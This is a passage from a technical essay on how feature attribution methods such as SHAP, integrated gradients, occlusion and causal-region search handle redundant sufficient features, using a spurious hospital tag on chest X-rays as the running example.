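For this reason, *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) recommends attributing the logit rather than the probability. In the paper's example, the logit is the sum of two inputs and the baseline is zero. With inputs of 50 and 0, the first input gets a score of 0.5 for the probability. With inputs of 100 and 100, the first input's score falls to 0.25 even though its value has doubled.

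But one can't tell from a logit score whether the tag is sufficient. If the constant in the formula is −10 instead of −3, the scores are still 8 for the lesion and 6 for the tag, but the tag alone gives a probability of 2%, the lesion alone 12%, and both together 98%. At a cutoff of 50%, this model follows an AND rule, yet its logit map is identical to that of the OR rule. To tell them apart, one has to add the tag's score to the baseline logit, which gives 3 for the OR model and −4 for the AND model. The tag is sufficient only if this sum is above 0. The interaction term on the logit is 0 for both models, while on the probability it is −0.90 for the OR model and +0.84 for the AND model.

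A classifier with several categories has a logit for each, and the probability of any category depends on all the logits. A tag could make "diseased" more probable just by lowering the logit for "healthy", and a map of the "diseased" logit would then miss the tag. Shrikumar and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a feature's average score across all the categories from its score for each category.

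Switching to the logit also fails if the saturation happens earlier in the network. Shrikumar and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one hidden unit. A version for the X-rays is

$$h=\max(0,\,1-g-s),\qquad \text{logit}=3-6h.$$

With neither feature present, h is 1 and the logit is −3. Adding either feature lowers h to 0 and raises the logit to 3, and adding the other can't lower h any further. On an X-ray with both features, the gradient and occlusion therefore give 0 to both the lesion and the tag, even when applied to the logit. The original form of layer-wise relevance propagation, the method behind the horse maps, also gives both features 0. Shrikumar and colleagues describe it as the gradient times the input, apart from scale.

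Integrated gradients and Shapley values give each feature 3, because they include inputs where h has not yet reached 0. DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al.) also gives each feature 3. It compares each unit's activity with its activity on a reference input and passes the differences backwards, so a feature can get credit even where the gradient is zero. In a network like ResNet-18, Grad-CAM avoids saturation after the last grids of activity, because only an average and a linear formula lie between them and the logit. A grid that responds to the tag therefore keeps its weight whether or not a lesion is present. But if earlier layers have already merged the lesion and the tag into one saturated signal, Grad-CAM can't separate them.

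It is unclear how often trained networks saturate like this. Shrikumar and colleagues used several methods to choose which pixels to erase to turn one handwritten digit into another. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, which suggested to them that saturation is uncommon on those digits. But the digits had no added tag, so the test is weak evidence about pictures with two sufficient features.

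### Dilution, display scaling and region size

Even a method that splits credit equally can give the tag only a small share. Suppose the lesion has four parts, each sufficient for the diagnosis, and the method scores them separately. With the tag, there are five sufficient features. The first feature in each ordering gets all the credit, and each feature comes first in a fifth of the orderings, so the tag's Shapley value is 1/5. Integrated gradients give the same result for the corresponding formula, because ∫₀¹(1 − α)⁴ dα = 1/5. If the method scored the lesion as a single region, the tag would get 1/2. The model is the same in both cases, and a tag on a healthy patient's X-ray would still produce the diagnosis.

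Dilution can hide spurious features too. In the chest X-ray study by Zech and colleagues, about 36 of 49 regions were each enough to identify the hospital. If a model assigned a label whenever any of 36 such regions was present, each would have a Shapley value of 1/36, or less than 3%. The map would show a faint tint over most of the image, which a viewer could easily mistake for noise.

Trained models don't always dilute credit as much as theory predicts, because they may not use every redundant feature. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) predicts that an original feature keeps 1/m of its credit when it is one of m identical features. Its experiment added up to 100 exact copies for each group of features in EMBER-2018, a malware dataset, leaving the underlying signs of malware unchanged. With LightGBM, a program that builds decision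 trees, the originals lost 40–50% of their credit and then hardly any more, because the trees made little use of additional copies. With XGBoost, a similar program, some groups lost more than 80–90% while a few gained credit.

Attribution methods can also dilute credit in neural networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect motifs, which are short patterns in DNA. When a sequence contained several copies of a motif, DeepLIFT spread the credit for the motif's presence over all of them.

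Display scaling is another source of error. Software often stretches an attribution map so that the highest score gets the brightest colour. The next table shows the effect of this scaling for the model σ(−3 + 8g + 6s).

| Method | Lesion | Tag | Tag's brightness relative to the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the probability | 0.00013 | 0.00010 | 75% |
| Occlusion, probability | 0.047 | 0.007 | 14% |
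| Integrated gradients, probability | 0.544 | 0.408 | 75% |
| Shapley values, probability | 0.497 | 0.456 | 92% |
| Any of the four methods, logit | 8 | 6 | 75% |

After scaling, the occlusion map has a bright lesion and a faint tag. It looks like the map of a model that depends on the lesion, although hiding the lesion lowers the probability by less than five percentage points. The raw scores would reveal the problem, because they add up to 0.054, while hiding both features at once lowers the probability by 0.953. Scaling helps the gradient in this example because saturation shrinks both of its scores by the same factor. If the scores were exactly 0, as under the strict OR rule, the brightest spot would come from small fluctuations elsewhere in the picture.

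Region size matters when people compare the credit given to a lesion and a tag. Suppose the lesion covers 4,000 pixels and the tag 400, and integrated gradients give them totals of 0.544 and 0.408. The lesion has more total credit, but the tag has 7.5 times as much per pixel on average. Totals measure how much of the output the method attributes to each region, but viewers' eyes are drawn to bright pixels. A large spurious feature, such as the background of a photograph, could therefore have the higher total and still look dim.

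With occlusion, if the grey square is smaller than the lesion, the uncovered part may still be sufficient for the classifier. The lesion then scores close to 0 wherever the square is placed, even if the image has no tag.

### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

So far the baseline has been a single X-ray without either feature. SHAP usually averages over many examples from a dataset instead, in one of two ways. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal, fill in a missing feature from any X-ray in the dataset. Conditional Shapley values fill it in only from X-rays that match the features already in place. Suppose the calculation has added the tag but not the lesion. The interventional version takes the lesion's value from a random X-ray, while the conditional version takes it from a random X-ray with a tag.

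Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional values and used interventional ones as an approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that SHAP should be defined with the interventional values instead. Their counterexample matches a training set with q = 1, where half of the X-rays have both features and half have neither. The model uses only the lesion, so f = g, and its average output is 1/2. If the tag is added first, the conditional calculation keeps only X-rays with a tag, which all show a lesion, so the average output rises to 1. If the tag is added second, the output doesn't change. The tag's conditional Shapley value is therefore 1/4, the same as the lesion's, although the model ignores the tag. The interventional values are 1/2 for the lesion and 0 for the tag.

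A one-sided mixture gives the same result, because every X-ray with a tag still shows a lesion. Worse, conditional Shapley values can't distinguish the lesion-only rule from the OR rule there. They depend only on the model's outputs for kinds of X-ray that occur in the data, and the two rules agree on all of these. With equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients, each feature gets 1/4 under either rule. Interventional values do distinguish them, because they include X-rays with a tag and no lesion. They give the tag 0 under the lesion-only rule and 1/4 under the OR rule. (The 1/4 rises to 1/2 if all the replacement X-rays come from healthy patients, whose output starts at 0.)

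This also happens with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten measurements of each patient. The model did not use seven of the ten, but conditional Shapley values gave all seven some credit.

They also describe a problem that would be severe for images. If no other example in the data shares any of an input's values, then fixing one feature leaves only that input. Whichever feature comes first gets all the credit, so averaging over the orders gives every feature the same score. Two X-rays rarely match exactly, even in a small region. A conditional map of an X-ray therefore needs a looser standard of matching or a second model that generates plausible tissue, and either choice can change the scores.

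Some researchers want the credit that conditional values give to unused features. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses body mass index but not weight, where weight still gets credit because knowing it changes the model's expected output. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) notes that such indirect influence can help find undesirable proxies, as in redlining, where lenders used a neighbourhood as a stand-in for race. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), Chen, Janizek and colleagues conclude that whether to use conditional values depends on the application.

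Interventional scores seem clearly right for the hospital tag, because a search for shortcuts is about the model and not about correlations in the data. The usual objection is that these scores rely on unnatural combinations of features, on which a model may behave oddly. This is a serious problem when a method mixes arbitrary patches from different chests, but less so when it adds the tag to a healthy patient's X-ray, since a healthy person could well visit the specialist hospital.

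### The impossibility theorems

The OR and AND rules get the same scores but behave differently. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such pairs of models are easy to find for every method that is both complete and linear. Linear means that if a model is a sum of functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both conditions.

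The theorems concern how a model's output behaves when one feature of an input varies within a certain distance of its present value and everything else stays fixed. A user wants to decide between two descriptions of that behaviour, for example that the output stays constant or that it changes by at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues use the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray as an example. They prove that for any behaviour within the range and any number φ, there is a model that behaves that way and for which the feature's attribution score is φ.

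The proof relies on changing the model outside the range the user asked about. A complete method's score depends on how the output changes all the way from the baseline to the input. The model can therefore be adjusted between the two, outside that range, until the score reaches the desired value, without altering the behaviour the user asked about.

It follows that no rule for reading the scores is reliable for all models. Let specificity be the lowest probability, over all models with one behaviour, that the user correctly recognises it. Let sensitivity be the same for models with the other behaviour. Then

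$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and a user who ignores the map and flips a coin does just as well.

The theorems assume that the feature can vary continuously and that the baseline includes values outside the range in question. The family of possible models must also be rich enough to combine the chosen local behaviour with simple piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not, and their scores do reveal the behaviour. A bigger limitation is that the guarantee has to hold even for the worst model in the family, which could be one that no ordinary training would produce.

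Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten for each of eight datasets (five tabular and three image). They varied a feature by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution scores could identify the features with the largest effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The theorem extends to groups of features, but each feature in the image experiments was a single pixel, so these experiments are only weak evidence about a whole tag.

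Whether the tag affects the output on this X-ray is also a different question from whether it would affect the output for a healthy patient. On an X-ray with both features, the OR rule's output stays constant as the tag fades, so the gradient's score of 0 correctly answers the first question, and the 1/2 from integrated gradients would be a false alarm. The 1/2 is more useful to someone worried about the tag on another patient's X-ray, although the AND rule would produce the same score.

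The theorems show that we can't infer a model's behaviour from its SHAP or integrated gradients scores, even though both methods satisfy completeness and linearity. Sarpong and Commey incorrectly describe this result as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a simpler approach works, in which the user changes the feature many times and records the output. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, enough trials will detect a change of size ε with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes, without false alarms. In their example, ten watermark pixels vary by 5%, and about 20,000 model runs are enough to detect a 1% change in output more than 90% of the time.

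### Newer work on redundant features

Several papers from 2026 address redundancy directly but disagree about how much credit a redundant feature should get. *TempShap* (2026), which studies time-series forecasts, compares each method's scores with the joint value of two redundant features, meaning the loss when both are missing. Occlusion assigns 0% of the joint value under the OR rule and 200% under the AND rule, while Shapley values assign 100% under both. In an experiment with two noisy copies of one signal, Shapley scores differed from leave-one-out scores, which work like occlusion, when the copies were strongly correlated. The difference disappeared when the correlation was 0.20, so redundancy was the cause.

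*TempShap* also deleted data in each method's order of importance and measured how much the forecasts worsened. Shapley rankings did better than leave-one-out rankings, but the advantage disappeared when the test replaced the deleted data with values that fitted the remaining data. This conditional filling can use a redundant copy to restore the information that the deletion was meant to remove.

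Other methods aim to give redundant features no credit. *MinShap* (2026) replaces the Shapley average with the smallest contribution that a feature makes in any context. This suits feature selection, where the goal is to discard redundant features. Under the OR rule, the tag contributes 1 when the other feature is absent and 0 when it is present, so the minimum is 0. The minimum is also 0 under the AND rule, where neither feature is redundant. To conclude that a feature with a minimum of 0 is redundant, *MinShap* therefore needs an extra condition, null monotonicity, which the AND rule must violate.

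*MCIR* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) measures how much information a feature carries about the model's output beyond what related features carry. The score applies to a whole dataset, not to one picture, and an exactly redundant feature gets 0. In a one-sided mixture with a clear lesion, the tag would score 0 for a model that follows the OR rule, because the lesion already determines the output on every X-ray in the data. The method did best in experiments with artificial near-duplicates, and its results on real data were mixed.

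The case for such scores is that two copies of one measurement shouldn't count twice. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) require that, as two features become copies of each other, their explanation approach the one the method gives after merging them. They report that SHAP and gradient-based methods fail this requirement. The requirement makes sense for a person's height in inches and in centimetres. A lesion and a hospital tag can be just as strongly correlated in a training set, but a search for shortcuts needs to distinguish between them, and merging them would prevent that.

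Shapley values give the tag a nonzero score under the OR rule, but computing them takes many runs of the network. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 features, so adding them in even one order takes 10,000 runs, compared with 20 to 300 for integrated gradients. Scoring regions instead of pixels is the usual way to reduce the number of runs, but the tag's score then depends on where the region boundaries lie. A simpler method is to add the tag to an image without a lesion and record the change in the output, which is 1 for the OR rule, 0 for the AND rule and 0.905 for the sigmoid model. This takes only two runs for each baseline image, but someone must already suspect the tag and be able to insert it realistically. As a general measure of importance, it would miss any feature that works only in combination with others.

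Oh's method makes a similar comparison for every feature. It measures a feature's effect when added by itself to a background example, its effect when removed from the original input, and the effect of all the remaining features together. It labels a feature "redundant" if the feature's effect is weaker in context than alone and the remaining features make up for at least half of the loss. It labels a feature that needs another feature "amplified". Under the OR rule, the tag would be labeled redundant. In this setting that label is a warning, because it means the tag has an effect of its own.

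On trained models with known rules, the labels were correct 86–88% of the time, compared with about 50% for the sign and size of interaction values alone. Accuracy was lower for redundant features, at 74%. The same labelling rules worked about as well when applied to Shapley values and their interactions, so the advantage comes from comparing the three effects, not from how Oh estimates them. Oh also looked at pairs of features with nearly identical SHAP values in four real datasets. When both features had stable labels, 45–57% of these pairs had different labels.

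Oh tested the method only on tabular data, where the features are already defined. With 100 background examples, the method needs about 300 runs of the model per feature, so an X-ray divided into 49 regions would take roughly 14,800 runs. The regions would also have to separate the tag from the lesion.

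## Methods that find one sufficient region and methods that find several

All these methods give every region a score. Methods that search for a small sufficient region can stop once they find one, but under the OR rule an X-ray with both a lesion and a tag has at least two such regions.

### Searching for the smallest region

Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, use a mask m that gives each pixel a value from 0, which blurs it fully, to 1, which keeps it. For a fixed area a, they look for the mask that gives the highest output:

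$$m_a=\underset{m\,:\,\text{area}(m)=a}{\operatorname{argmax}}\ \Phi(m\otimes x),$$

where x is the picture, Φ is the model's score for the category, and m ⊗ x is the partly blurred picture. The mask has to be smooth, because an unrestricted search tends to exploit oddities of the network. They repeat the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the picture. The smallest area whose output reaches a chosen level Φ₀ gives the "extremal perturbation".

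Under the OR rule, the lesion and the tag each keep the output at 1, so a perfect search would return whichever is smaller. If the tag covers 400 pixels and the lesion 4,000, the search returns the tag, and the map exposes the shortcut. But if a fragment of 200 lesion pixels is enough for the diagnosis, the search returns the fragment, and the map looks as if the model uses only the lesion. In both cases, the tag would cause the same errors on healthy patients.

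Real searches are not perfect, and where they start can matter. Fong and colleagues start with a mask that keeps everything and improve it in small steps. An older version of the method, which charges a fixed price κ for each pixel kept, makes the effect easy to calculate. Let g and s be the fractions of the lesion and the tag that the mask keeps. Keeping slightly more of one pixel changes the objective at a rate of

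$$\frac{1-s}{4000}-\kappa\ \text{ for a lesion pixel,}\qquad \frac{1-g}{400}-\kappa\ \text{ for a tag pixel.}$$

At the start g = s = 1, so both rates are −κ and the two features fade together. As they fade, a tag pixel becomes worth ten times as much as a lesion pixel, so the tag recovers first. This makes the lesion worth even less, and it fades away. If the features are the same size, small differences in the starting mask determine the result, because whichever feature fades faster makes the other worth more.

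Scoring the logit can prevent this. In the model σ(−3 + 8g + 6s), the logit is 11 with both features, 5 with the lesion alone and 3 with the tag alone. Fong and colleagues normally score the logit, and they set the required score, Φ₀, to the score of the unaltered picture. Here that is 11, which only a mask that keeps both features can reach. The method can still drop the tag if Φ₀ is set lower, or if the network saturates before the logit, as in the example with one hidden unit.

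They also describe a deletion version, which looks for the region whose removal lowers the output most, and a hybrid that maximises the difference between the output with only the region visible and the output with only the region hidden. The smallest regions that fully achieve each aim are:

| Version | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Preservation | lesion or tag | lesion and tag |
| Deletion | lesion and tag | lesion or tag |
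| Hybrid | lesion and tag | lesion and tag |

Running the preservation and deletion versions on the same X-ray would therefore distinguish the two rules in principle. But under a strict OR rule, the deletion search has little to guide it, because the output doesn't fall until the mask has weakened both features.

### Information-bottleneck attribution

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, add noise inside the network instead of blurring the picture. At each location in a middle layer, they keep a fraction λ of the signal R and replace the rest with noise ε that has the same mean and variance:

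$$Z=\lambda R+(1-\lambda)\varepsilon.$$

The method then sets λ to the values that minimise L_CE + βL_I, where L_CE is the classification error, L_I is an upper estimate of the information that gets through, and β controls how heavily that information is penalised. The finished map shows how many bits each region supplies.

Under the OR rule, dropping one feature reduces the information used without increasing the error, so the best solution keeps only the feature that takes fewer bits. A location takes more bits the further its activity is from the average, so a small tag that strongly activates the layer could take more bits than a larger lesion that activates it more weakly. The search starts with λ at about 0.993 everywhere and runs for only ten steps, so it could stop while both features are still partly visible.

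The method guarantees that a region with zero bits is not necessary for the prediction. Under the OR rule, the tag is indeed unnecessary as long as the lesion is visible, just as occlusion's score of 0 was correct. But this doesn't mean that the model ignores the tag. Schulz and colleagues note that the network might still use such a region when there is no noise.

### The two-patch experiment

Khakzar, Khorsandi and colleagues (2022), in *Do Explanations Explain?*, tested what attribution methods do when a picture has two sufficient features. They took a network trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and placed two patches on an image of random noise. They then optimised the pixels of both patches at once. The loss for patch 1 was

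$$L_1+\big(\Phi(1,2)-\Phi(2)\big)^2,$$

where Φ(1,2) is the output with both patches and Φ(2) is the output with patch 2 alone. L₁ pushes the output towards a fixed target, and the squared term penalises any change in the output when patch 1 disappears. Patch 2 had the same loss with the numbers swapped. When the optimisation succeeds, either patch alone gives the same output as both.

For each image, the team added up the credit inside each patch. They then calculated the correlation between the two totals across images, expecting a low correlation for a method that credits only one patch.

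A second experiment paired a working patch with a null patch, which activated a different category and had no effect on the category under study, whether or not the working patch was there. The team generated 1,000 such images and measured the relative credit that went to the null patch, where lower is better. (One method scored above 1, so these figures are not plain percentages.)

| Method | Correlation between two sufficient patches | Credit on a null patch |
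|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Gradient | 0.31 | 0.84 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.22 | 1.03 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| FullGrad | −0.13 | 1.00 |
| Information bottleneck | −0.22 | 0.21 |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.57 | 0.45 |
| Extremal perturbation | −0.68 | 0.05 |

Guided backpropagation is a gradient method that discards negative gradients during the backward pass. DeepSHAP estimates Shapley values using DeepLIFT, FullGrad combines gradients from all layers, and Grad-CAM++ is a variant of Grad-CAM with different weights.

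Extremal perturbation had the lowest correlation, as its definition suggests, and it highlights only one patch in the paper's example maps. The information bottleneck showed the same tendency, but more weakly. Khakzar and colleagues don't explain why Grad-CAM++, which doesn't search for a region, also scored low.

Guided backpropagation does best on the first test, but it also gives the null patch much of the credit. Khakzar and colleagues therefore warn that a method may highlight both sufficient patches only because it highlights everything. Someone looking for a shortcut would see the hospital tag highlighted on such a map whether or not the model used it. Grad-CAM has the best combination of scores, with a positive correlation and little credit on the null patch.

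The correlation is a crude measure, though, because it doesn't show how evenly a method splits credit between the patches. If a method divides a fixed total between them, any credit one patch gains is lost by the other, so the correlation is −1 even if the split is 51 to 49 in one image and 49 to 51 in the next. If the total varies, a method that always gives patch 1 twice as much as patch 2 has a correlation of 1. The correlation of 0.21 for integrated gradients is therefore not evidence that it split the credit equally.

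Extremal perturbation's 0.05 also needs a qualification, because the null patch always appeared beside a working one. In another test, the image had only one patch, which affected one category but not another. Extremal perturbation still produced similar maps for the two categories (a correlation of 0.76, against 0.05 for Grad-CAM). When the image contains no better feature, the search may select one that is irrelevant to the category.

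### Actual causes and responsibility

A method that lists several regions needs a definition of explanation that allows for more than one. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) takes its definition from the theory of actual causality. In the version it uses, a set of features is an actual cause of the label if changing the set would change the label and no smaller set would do. One may hold other features fixed while making the change, but only at their values in the picture.

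On an X-ray with both features, the tag alone is therefore not an actual cause under the OR rule, because the lesion would keep the label without it. The lesion and tag together are an actual cause. Mothilal and colleagues got a different answer because they let the lesion take a value it doesn't have in the picture, which Chockler and Halpern regard as an apparent oversight.

An explanation, by contrast, is a minimal set of features that guarantees the label in every context under consideration and overlaps with an actual cause. Chockler and Halpern illustrate the difference with an election in which three people can vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. If A and C vote, their votes together are the cause of the victory, but A's vote alone is an explanation, and so is C's. The lesion and the tag are likewise two separate explanations of the diagnosis.

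Responsibility turns these definitions into numbers. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, define a feature's responsibility as 1/k, where k is the size of the smallest actual cause that contains it. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, use "sufficient responsibility" instead, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest explanation that contains the feature. On an X-ray with both features, the values are:

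| Model | Responsibility (lesion, tag) | Sufficient responsibility (lesion, tag) |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion only | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| OR rule | ½, ½ | 1, 1 |
| AND rule | 1, 1 | ½, ½ |

Either measure separates the OR rule from the AND rule, which Shapley values can't do. But this comparison treats the lesion and the tag as single features. If the diagnosis needs either all 400 tag pixels or all 4,000 lesion pixels, each tag pixel has a sufficient responsibility of 1/400 and each lesion pixel 1/4,000, so the scores again depend on the size of the region.

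### Listing several regions

*One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020) introduced an early method of this kind, structured attention graphs. It divides the picture into a 7 × 7 grid and searches for combinations of squares that keep the model's confidence in the label high, by default at 90% of the original. The graph shows several such combinations and how removing one or two squares from each changes the confidence.

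*From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021) describes a study in which people predicted how a network would behave on partly covered pictures. All of the pictures had more than one sufficient combination. The graphs raised average accuracy from 57% to 86%. With Grad-CAM and another type of heatmap, accuracy was slightly lower than with no explanation, but the difference was not significant. The task is similar to predicting what a model would do with a tag and no lesion, so this is good evidence that a list can help people with such questions.

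Chockler, Kelly and Kroening's tool, MULTEX, doesn't depend on a fixed grid. It works in four steps:

1. It ranks the pixels by approximate responsibility, using an earlier tool called ReX. ReX cuts the picture into four random rectangles, tests which combinations keep the label when it masks the others, and subdivides the successful ones. It repeats this with 20 random starting partitions and averages the results.
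2. It places a circular "searchlight" at random and shows the model only the pixels inside. If the label doesn't return, it enlarges the circle a few times, then resets the size and moves towards an area of higher responsibility.
3. When the label does return, it starts again with a blank picture and adds pixels from inside the circle, in order of responsibility, until the label returns. This removes most of the unnecessary pixels.
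4. After many such searches, it keeps as many regions as it can without exceeding a chosen limit on overlap.

An exact search is not feasible because the number of minimal sufficient sets can grow exponentially with the number of pixels, so the steps are approximate. MULTEX looks for up to ten regions by default, but few pictures in the experiments had more than six.

The team tested three networks on about 3,900 pictures from ImageNet, about 1,450 from PASCAL VOC 2012 and 1,000 from ECSSD, a collection of complex scenes. The table below shows the share of pictures with at least two non-overlapping sufficient regions, calculated from the team's counts. In the last three columns, each region also had to reach 90% of the model's original confidence.

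| Network | ImageNet | VOC | ECSSD | ImageNet, 90% | VOC, 90% | ECSSD, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 92% | 80% | 84% | 48% | 36% | 45% |
| ConvNeXt | 98% | 91% | 92% | 13% | 13% | 18% |
| Vision transformer | 31% | 15% | 26% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

Images with several sufficient regions are therefore common, at least for the two convolutional networks. Many of these regions are parts of the same object, so shortcuts are not necessarily as common. In the 2026 paper, for example, a photograph of a starfish has four separate regions that are each enough for the label.

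For ConvNeXt on ImageNet, the confidence requirement cuts the share from 98% to 13%. Chockler and colleagues infer that a few pixels are enough to determine this network's label, but that high confidence in the label requires many.

With the 90% requirement, structured attention graphs found more than one region in 30% of the ImageNet pictures for ResNet50, while MULTEX did so in 48%. Structured attention graphs also count a region as sufficient if the label has enough confidence, even when another label has higher confidence. With the threshold near zero, one of their explanations was for a label the network ranked 831st out of 1,000.

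MULTEX took about 15 seconds per picture on a machine with several graphics processors, and structured attention graphs took about 10 seconds at their default setting. At 15 seconds each, 10,000 X-rays would take about 42 hours, which is practical for an audit, though someone would still have to look through the lists.

### Shortcuts in a list of regions

One of MULTEX's results appears to show a shortcut. ResNet50 labels a photograph of a tennis player "racket", and MULTEX found three regions that are each sufficient for that label. Two include part of the racket and give a confidence of about 0.23. The third is part of the player's shorts and gives a confidence of 0.25. A method that stopped after the first region could easily have missed the shorts.

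For the X-rays, an ideal list would have two entries under the OR rule, the lesion and the tag, and a single entry containing both under the AND rule. This is more informative than an attribution map that gives each feature half of the credit. But the list doesn't rank the two features by how many other patients each one affects, and a tag that isn't on the list may still be sufficient. By default, ReX subdivides only the smallest successful combination of rectangles at each step. If the lesion is in one rectangle and the tag in another, it continues with the smaller rectangle and drops the other. New random partitions make it likely, but not certain, that ReX will also explore the tag. A pixel with zero responsibility can't be in any region on the list.

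Having several sufficient regions in one picture can also distort the usual tests of attribution maps. A deletion curve removes pixels in the order of their scores and records how the model's confidence falls, and many researchers take a fast fall as a sign of a good map. Confidence fell more slowly for the starfish (a score of 0.32) than for a bison with one sufficient region (0.1), because all four of the starfish's regions had to be removed. Chockler and colleagues conclude that a slow fall can reflect the picture rather than a bad map, which seems right. They also argue that a map needs to hide the additional regions to get a fast fall, but the OR rule is a counterexample. Under that rule, confidence falls soonest if the lesion and the tag are removed first, which is the order given by a map that scores both highly.

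### Sufficient, necessary and complete regions

Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, extend ReX to necessary regions and to "complete" ones, which are minimal regions that are both sufficient and necessary. Under the OR rule, the complete region contains both the lesion and the tag, although either is sufficient. Under the AND rule, the sufficient and complete regions are the same. A complete region much larger than the sufficient region is therefore a reason to look for a second sufficient feature. The complete region alone is not enough to distinguish the rules, and neither is the result of Fong and colleagues' hybrid search.

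The algorithm adds pixels to a blank picture in order of responsibility and removes the same pixels from the original. It stops when the classifier gives the first picture the original label with enough confidence and no longer gives that label to the second. This took about 6 seconds per picture for ResNet50 and 16 for Swin-T, a type of vision transformer.

Their examples also suggest that a small region on a blank background may not be a fair test. ResNet50 labels one photograph "washbasin" with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient region gets the same label with a confidence of only 0.04, which can still be the highest of 1,000 categories. A region that is sufficient on a blank background may also stop being sufficient when more of the picture is added. In another photograph, a small region is sufficient for "ladybug", but adding no more than 20 pixels from the same photograph changes the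 label to "eft", a young newt. The full photograph is labeled "ladybug" again.

Chockler and colleagues defend masking on the grounds that a photograph with something in front of its subject is still a valid image. This is a good argument for covering a corner of a picture, but it is less convincing when only 3–5% of the picture remains, the average size of ReX's explanations, because a network sees few pictures so heavily masked in training.

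The label the classifier gives the blank picture also matters, especially when there are only two categories. If that label is the one being explained, the smallest sufficient region is empty. This could easily happen with ISIC, where a classifier might label the blank picture benign. A search for regions sufficient for "benign" would then return an empty region, even if the classifier relies on the coloured patch.

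To remedy this, Kelly and Chockler suggest requiring a minimum confidence, as MULTEX can, or requiring that a region be sufficient in several contexts. They allow hidden pixels to be filled from another image instead of with a single colour. For the hospital tag, the contexts could be X-rays of healthy patients, which would turn the search into a test on edited images. However, Kelly and Chockler's experiments set every hidden pixel to 0.

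## Testing attribution maps with mixed training sets

Nobody knows in advance which rule a trained network follows, so researchers test attribution methods on networks they have tried to teach a known shortcut. They usually add a spurious feature to some of the training images, train a network, and count a map as right if it highlights the added feature. Sarpong and Commey describe a more careful version for text, proposed by Bastings and colleagues. The experimenter inserts shortcut words, verifies that the trained model uses them, and only then checks whether the method ranks those words near the top.

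The verification is easy to get wrong when the genuine feature is also sufficient. Suppose a researcher trains ten networks on the one-sided mixture, with tags on half of the diseased patients' X-rays. Six learn the OR rule and four learn the lesion-only rule, but all ten are equally accurate on new X-rays from the same mixture. If the researcher assumed that all ten relied on the tag, a method that highlighted the tag exactly when the network relied on it would score only 60%. A method that highlighted every visible object, regardless of what the network relied on, would score 100% and wrongly rank higher.

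### The caption experiment

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) trained four networks to recognise zebras, cabs and cucumbers in photographs with a caption written across the bottom. Each network had a different noise rate p, the chance that a random word, such as "rabbit", replaced the correct caption. At p = 0 every cab had the caption "cab", and at p = 0.3 three in ten had a random word instead.

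If the random words were seldom "zebra", "cab" or "cucumber", these sets resemble the one-sided mixture, because the caption could be uninformative but rarely named the wrong class. A network could classify by the caption when it named a class and by the photograph otherwise, with almost no loss of accuracy.

To find out which feature each network used, the team tested it on photographs without captions, expecting accuracy to stay high if the network used the photograph and fall if it did not. For cabs, accuracy stayed high at every noise rate, so the team concluded that all four networks used the photograph more than the caption. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose with the noise rate, so the networks seemed to depend on the caption when it was reliable. One network can therefore rely on the same kind of spurious feature more for some classes than for others, perhaps because some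 objects are easier to recognise.

The team then asked 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the networks from attribution maps. They used only the networks with 0% and 100% noise, and made the maps with integrated gradients and with SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of a picture. Each person saw maps from one network, four pictures at a time, and rated how important the photograph and the caption each were on ten-point scales.

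Participants correctly identified the more important feature 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were very confident about as often when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one kind of map led people to the right feature, the other kind did not.

This result is widely cited against attribution maps, but half of the answers it treats as correct are doubtful. High accuracy without captions shows that the photograph is sufficient, but the network may still use the caption, since a network that follows the OR rule would also do well without one. To rule that out, the team would have had to test cucumber photographs captioned "cab", or captions without photographs. So at 0% noise, someone who thought the caption mattered for cabs may have been partly right. At 100% noise, the captions carried no information about the class, so the photograph was clearly the correct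 answer. People still saw no difference between the two features for cabs in that condition, which is better evidence against the maps than the overall 52%.

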